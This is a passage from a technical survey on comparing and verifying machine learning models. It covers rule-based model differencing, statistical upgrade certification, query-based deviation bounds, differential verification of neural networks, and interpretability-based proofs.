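Maximum deviation identifies the worst disagreement between two models but doesn't show overall where they differ. Several of the same researchers had already worked on that problem. In *What Changed?* (2021), Nair, Mattetti and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that users had come to trust for elderly patients. An update improved the system's overall accuracy but introduced errors for those patients.

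Nair and colleagues' method approximates each model with a short set of rules, then matches the rules in one set to those in the other. A penalty for dropping the first set's rules from the second makes differences in wording more likely to reflect real changes. To test the method, they changed the training labels of people covered by one rule, retrained the model and checked whether the comparison flagged that rule. It almost always flagged the rule when they changed most of the labels and kept the penalty small. With a large penalty, old rules tended to remain even when the data no longer supported them.

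The method works for any model that gives yes-or-no answers, whether or not the model itself is readable. However, the rules are post hoc explanations and have the weakness that Rudin described. In a comparison of a random forest and a boosted ensemble on Adult Income, the rules matched the boosted ensemble's predictions 94% of the time but the forest's only 81% of the time. The rule sets may therefore differ where the models do not, and they may miss real differences between the models.

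Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, point out that the earlier work never measured how well its rules predict actual disagreements. Their method, the Joint Surrogate Tree, approximates both models with decision trees that share their upper branches and separate only lower down. It turns the places where the two trees give different answers into rules such as "the models disagree about people over 40 with low savings". Across their comparisons, the joint tree needed about 21 rules on average, against 337 for two separately trained trees. But its recall, the share of real disagreements that the rules find, was about 23% lower.

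Haldar and colleagues' results varied widely. For a neural network and a boosted ensemble on Adult Income, 18 rules covered 88% of the disagreements, and 96% of the cases they flagged were real disagreements. For two ensembles on home-equity credit data, which disagreed on 17% of cases, the rules covered only 6% of the disagreements, and three quarters of the cases they flagged were false alarms. The method compares only final labels, so it can miss large differences in predicted probability. It can show where two models commonly disagree but can't rule out large disagreements.

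Two papers from 2026 offer statistical guarantees instead. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and a range of operating conditions. A testing tool, which needs no access to the model's internals, would then estimate an upper bound on the system's failure rate by randomly varying its inputs. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, for which exact answers are available, the tool's estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities. The method assumes that certain scores follow a normal distribution, after a transformation if necessary, which is not always true. A limit on the failure rate also permits rare disasters. In the earlier hospital example, a model that failed only for the one hypothermic patient in a thousand could meet a 1% limit.

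*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) addresses whether to replace an old model with a new one. The developer first lists the groups that matter and sets the largest acceptable drop in average performance for each. Both models then run on the same fresh examples. The new model replaces the old one only if there is high confidence from the results that no group's average performance has dropped by more than its limit.

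This test is stricter than the common practice of releasing a model unless a test detects harm, because a small or noisy test can easily miss harm. In a simulation with 32 groups and 512 examples per group, the common rule released a slightly harmful model 99.7% of the time, while the stricter rule released it 2.6% of the time. Unlike maximum deviation, the stricter test measures whether the new model is worse, not just different. But it covers only group averages, so it gives no guarantee for individual predictions, unlisted groups or a population that later changes.

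The procedure also needs a lot of data. On a public set of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues had 35 to 37 test examples per digit and allowed a drop of three percentage points. The procedure kept the old model in every run, even in a follow-up experiment where the new one was more accurate on average. With the general-purpose bound they used and a 5% error rate, a new model that scored exactly as well as the old one would need about 6,700 examples per group to pass. If one patient in a thousand is hypothermic, a hospital would need about 6.7 million records to certify that group. Computing the maximum deviation below 35°C requires no records from such patients, but it depends on a reference model that is already right about them.

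## How far the case for interpretability extends: black boxes, neural networks and explanations

The exact methods for trees and additive models each exploit a particular structure. Wei and colleagues wanted a more general reason to expect interpretable models to be easier to check, so they also analysed a search that works on any model, including a black box. The search submits an input to both models and uses their outputs to choose the next input. Wei and colleagues argue that it needs fewer queries when both models are interpretable.

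### The general argument

Let Δ(x) = f(x) − f0(x). One search is for the input where Δ is highest, and a second is for the input where it is lowest. The first search's simple regret after q queries is the true maximum minus the highest value found. If the true maximum is 0.85 and the highest value found is 0.75, the simple regret is 0.1.

The bounds on simple regret come from research on "multi-armed bandits", the problem of finding the best of many options by trying them. The algorithm Wei and colleagues have in mind divides the inputs into smaller and smaller regions and queries the region that could still contain the highest value. It can only rule out a region after a few queries if there is some limit on how fast the function changes. A function h is Lipschitz of order β if

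|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ c · ℓ(x, y)^β

for every pair of inputs x and y, where ℓ is the normalised distance between them and c is a constant. When β = 1, c is a limit on the function's slope.

Wei and colleagues assume that an interpretable function splits into a few easily found pieces and is Lipschitz within each, though it may jump at the borders. A decision tree's pieces are its leaves, where the output is constant, so the Lipschitz constant c is 0. A linear function needs only one piece. The assumption also covers oblique trees, which the exact method does not cover.

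The pieces of f and f0 overlap in some number of regions, which Wei and colleagues call π (it has nothing to do with circles). Within each region Δ is also Lipschitz, because it can't change by more than the changes in f and f0 combined. The search can therefore give each region an equal share of its q queries. Its simple regret is then at most of order

(π/q)^(β/(d + 2β))

where d is the number of features and β is the smaller of the two models' orders. For two black boxes, the corresponding bound is

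(ln q / q)^(1/(v + 2))

Here v is the near-optimality dimension, which describes how widely the nearly best inputs are spread. Roughly, the number of balls of radius ε that fit among the inputs whose values are within ε of the maximum grows like ε^(−v). The nearly best inputs are concentrated around a few peaks when v is 0, but a large v means the search has many places to look.

This example assumes 8 regions and β = 1, and leaves out the constants that both bounds omit. With two features, the exponent is 1/4, so a simple regret of 0.1 requires 8/q = 0.0001, or 80,000 queries. With ten features, the exponent is 1/12, and the same simple regret requires 8 trillion queries.

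These figures are so high partly because the bandit results allow for models with random outputs. For deterministic models, an evenly spaced grid in each region has a simple regret of order (π/q)^(β/d), which means 800 queries with two features and 80 billion with ten. This is still impractical for a mortgage model with dozens of features. The exact method needed only 200 look-ups for an additive model with 20 features because it could treat each feature separately, which smoothness alone doesn't allow.

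### Problems with the comparison

Both formulas are upper bounds, so a smaller bound does not prove a smaller regret. The black-box bound can even be the smaller of the two. If v = 0, it reaches 0.1 after about 650 queries, regardless of the number of features.

Wei and colleagues' argument depends on the black box's v being much larger than d/β, the maximum v within the smooth regions of two interpretable models. If v equals d/β, the exponents are the same and the only difference is between π and ln q. In the two-feature example, the black-box bound after 80,000 queries would then be 0.109 instead of 0.1. So the advantage is large only if the black box is much less smooth than the interpretable model. That may well be true of some black boxes, but Wei and colleagues do not estimate v for any model, and their case studies do not use this search.

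A more basic problem is that the assumption is about smoothness, not human understanding. Wei and colleagues themselves point out that their analysis applies to Lipschitz neural networks, which are designed to limit how fast their outputs can change but which nobody can read. Any network built from weighted sums and the common ReLU function (which replaces negative numbers with zero) is also Lipschitz, with the whole input space as a single piece. Its constant c may be enormous, and the stated bounds leave c out even though it matters a lot in practice. With β = 1 and ten features, for example, a function ten times as steep needs a grid with 10^10 times as many points.

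The assumption also excludes some readable models. An Explainable Boosting Machine with 20 features and ten steps per feature can have 10^20 constant pieces, far more than "a few". People can still read it one feature at a time, and the exact method easily finds its maximum deviation from a tree.

The advantage also disappears if even one model is a black box, because that model could make Δ arbitrarily rough. Wei and colleagues give the same bound for one black box as for two. The case with one is probably the most common in practice, since developers will often want to compare a new neural network with a trusted scoring system. Wei and colleagues suggest that further assumptions might improve the bound, but don't identify any.

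### Comparing two neural networks

A query-based search ignores a network's weights, which the developer normally has. Wei and colleagues left open the case of two neural networks, but other researchers had published methods for it in 2020. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) considered compression, where a developer rounds or deletes some of a network's weights so that it can run on a small device. The original network is the reference f0 and the compressed one is f. Differential verification means proving that |f(x) − f0(x)| stays below some ε for every input in a region, which is the same as proving an upper bound on the maximum deviation.

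Subtracting the range of one network's output from the range of the other's can overstate how much the networks differ, because it doesn't account for both receiving the same input. Paulsen and colleagues show this with f(x) = 2.1x and f0(x) = 2x, for x between −1 and 1. The outputs range from −2.1 to 2.1 and from −2 to 2, so subtracting the ranges gives a difference of up to 4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which is never more than 0.1.

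ReluDiff instead tracks the difference through both networks at once, one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron outputs a in f and its counterpart outputs b in f0, and the next layer multiplies them by weights w and w0. Then

w·a − w0·b = w·(a − b) + (w − w0)·b

The first term carries forward the existing difference, and the second adds the difference due to the new weights. Say a − b is between −0.1 and 0.1, b is between 0 and 2, w = 3 and w0 = 2.9. The new difference is then between −0.3 and 0.5. If a is between 0 and 2.1, subtracting the separate ranges would give −5.8 to 6.3.

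Each neuron applies the ReLU after the weighted sum. If both neurons' sums are positive, the difference passes through unchanged, and if both are negative, it becomes zero. If the signs are uncertain, the new difference is somewhere between zero and the old one, and ReluDiff has to use an approximate bound. These approximations accumulate over the layers. When the final bound is too loose, ReluDiff splits the input region and repeats the analysis on each part.

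As a basic test, Paulsen and colleagues compared a network with an exact copy of itself. ReluDiff proved in under a second that the two never differ by more than a tiny amount. Of two leading tools for single networks, one timed out after several hours and the other could not prove it. ReluDiff also proved 745 of 842 properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, recognizing handwritten digits and recognizing human activity, and no other tool proved more than 413.

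Later in 2020, Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, tightened the approximation at the ReLU by keeping bounds as formulas in the inputs for longer, instead of replacing them with fixed numbers. They illustrate the gain on a small network and a copy with its weights rounded to whole numbers:

| Method | Bounds on the difference |
| --- | --- |
| Subtracting separate ranges | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
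| NeuroDiff | −1.65 to 1.18 |

In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) went further with a tool called VeryDiff. It represents the values in each network, and the difference between them, as sums of the same unknown quantities, so variation common to both networks cancels out. VeryDiff proved 150 cases on pruned collision-avoidance networks and 352 on digit-recognition networks, while α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, proved 121 and 175. In a separate comparison, VeryDiff proved 169 cases to NeuroDiff's 121, and 457 to its 410.

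VeryDiff was worse at finding inputs where the networks differ by more than the limit. On the digit networks it found 62, while α,β-CROWN found 110. This is a drawback for maximum deviation, because an upper bound alone doesn't give an expert a worst input to examine.

Tracking differences also did not help prove that two networks always give the same label, because even a tiny difference can change the label near a decision boundary. Teuber and colleagues therefore required the same label only where the reference network's confidence exceeds a threshold. On networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff proved 77 such cases and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

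### Limits on size and similarity

Deciding whether the outputs of two ReLU networks stay within ε of each other is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, as with tree ensembles. VeryDiff can fail to reach an answer.

The networks also need to be similar. ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff pair each neuron with a counterpart, and Teuber and colleagues warn that their speed advantage may shrink as the weights diverge. If a developer trains a second network from scratch, a neuron that responds to high debt might end up in a different position in its layer. The paired weights would then be largely unrelated, and the term (w − w0)·b would be large throughout. Differential verification is therefore much better suited to checking a small update to an approved medical device than to checking a neural network that replaces a credit score.

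If the reference is a decision tree, only the network's highest and lowest outputs in each leaf matter, as with additive models. An eight-leaf reference therefore turns the comparison into eight problems about a single network, which standard verifiers can attempt. So a readable reference can help even when the assessed model is a neural network, provided the analyst has its weights. But a leaf, such as every applicant with a debt-to-income ratio above 52%, may be far larger than the neighbourhoods these verifiers usually handle.

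Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) give some idea of what is feasible over large regions. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, they adapted VeryDiff's method to compare one network's outputs on two nearby inputs, anywhere in a large input space. The previous best method could handle 15 ReLU neurons. Theirs handled networks with 500 neurons in a layer, or with six layers of 50, which are much larger but still small.

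Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked on the same one-network problem in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. When a bound is too loose, their tool splits the problem into two cases, one where the difference at a chosen pair of neurons is positive and one where it is negative. On 817 problems, this worked better than splitting on the sign of an individual neuron's input, although the tool can still raise false alarms. The idea might also work for two networks, since VeryDiff also tracks a difference for each pair of neurons.

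Two other projects do compare two models, one of which is a modified copy of the other. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to bound the gap between a network and a version for encrypted data, in which polynomials replace the usual activation functions. *SimCert* (2026) offers a probabilistic guarantee that a compressed network behaves like the original, and criticises ReluDiff and NeuroDiff for giving no diagnostic information when a proof fails.

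### Using an explanation as a stand-in

For a network with no similar reference, one could try to use a post hoc explanation. Let f̂ be a simpler model that imitates f, such as a small tree. Wei and colleagues consider deviation functions that satisfy the triangle inequality:

D(f(x), f0(x)) ≤ D(f(x), f̂(x)) + D(f̂(x), f0(x))

The absolute difference satisfies the triangle inequality, but the squared difference does not. (For outputs of 0, 0.5 and 1, the squared difference between the first and last is 1, while the two steps add up to only 0.5.) With the absolute difference, the inequality holds at every input, so the maximum deviation of f from f0 is at most the maximum deviation of f from f̂ plus that of f̂ from f0.

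If f̂ and f0 are both small trees, the maximum deviation between them is easy to compute. Suppose it is 0.3, and f̂ is within 0.05 of the network everywhere in C. Then the network's maximum deviation from f0 is between 0.25 and 0.35, and an analyst can establish this without searching the network directly.

The bound is useful only if f̂ is close to f everywhere, because a large error on even one rare kind of patient could push the first maximum close to 1. Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that guaranteed its accuracy at every input. They add that finding the largest gap between f and f̂ may be no easier than the original problem.

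They suggest using quantile regression to train f̂ to limit its larger errors instead of its average error. This might produce better stand-ins, but a limit on the 99th percentile of errors still leaves the largest 1% without a limit. For tabular data, they also suggest imitating a neural network with a tree ensemble, since the clique search could then be used to compare the ensemble with f0. This too requires a guarantee that the ensemble imitates the network accurately at every input.

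### Circuits with proven accuracy

A stand-in for a neural network is easier to check when it is part of that network. Interpretability researchers often look for a "circuit", a subset of a network's components that is enough to reproduce some behaviour. They usually test a circuit on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that the circuit matches the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs.

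The region is a union of balls around chosen examples, the same shape that Wei and colleagues use for the certification set. For every input in the region, the circuit's output must be within a tolerance δ of the network's, while the components outside the circuit stay at fixed values. Hadad and colleagues place the network and the circuit side by side with a shared input, so that the verifier α,β-CROWN can treat them as one network. They start with all the components and remove one at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove that the outputs stay within δ of each other.

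They compared the resulting circuits with ones found by sampling, on four image datasets. The last column gives the share of sampled circuits that matched the network throughout the region.

| Dataset | Average size, sampled | Average size, proven | Sampled circuits that held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
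| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

All of the proven circuits held, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. But they took an average of 3 to 50 minutes each to find, compared with less than a second for the sampled ones.

This is the kind of guarantee that Wei and colleagues said was missing, although only for small vision networks and limited regions. Each circuit also has its own batch of examples, so covering a large certification set might require many circuits. The other half of the triangle inequality is still a problem too, because a circuit of 19 image filters is itself a neural network, and the exact methods for trees and additive models do not apply to it. An analyst would have to use another verifier to compare it with f0, and for many image tasks nobody has a suitable f0.

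### Whether understanding a network tightens a bound

Wei and colleagues' smoothness assumption doesn't test whether human understanding makes a model easier to check. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They then worked out how the models did this and used that knowledge to write shorter proofs that the models reach a minimum accuracy.

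The models attend much more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy whichever number gets the most attention. Checking all 16.8 million possible inputs showed an average accuracy of 99.92% and took about 2^47 arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues used the models' structure so that they had to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers. This proved an accuracy of at least 95.3% with about 2^25 operations, some four million times fewer.

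An even shorter proof, with about 2^21 operations, guaranteed only 70.2%. It relied on a trick based on knowing which parts of the calculation barely vary, and without that trick it would have guaranteed 34.9% for about the same amount of computation. The bounds also tended to be tighter for models that fitted the researchers' simplified description more closely, even when the proofs were the same length.

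This is better evidence for Wei and colleagues' general idea than their own regret bounds, because the understanding came from people working out what the network does. But the network has only one layer and the task is very simple. The proofs also concern average accuracy over all inputs, not the worst case, so a model with a proven accuracy of 95.3% could still be badly wrong on the remaining 4.7%.

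Gross and colleagues also ran into a problem that arises when comparing two networks. They simplified several parts of a model, and each simplification introduced a small error. Because they didn't know how the errors combined, they had to assume the worst case, which made the resulting bound useless even though the actual error was small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

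Researchers have since applied the approach to networks that do modular addition and similar algebraic tasks, where more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the approach is hard to use on larger models mainly because people have had to write the proofs by hand. The paper explores building the proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features.
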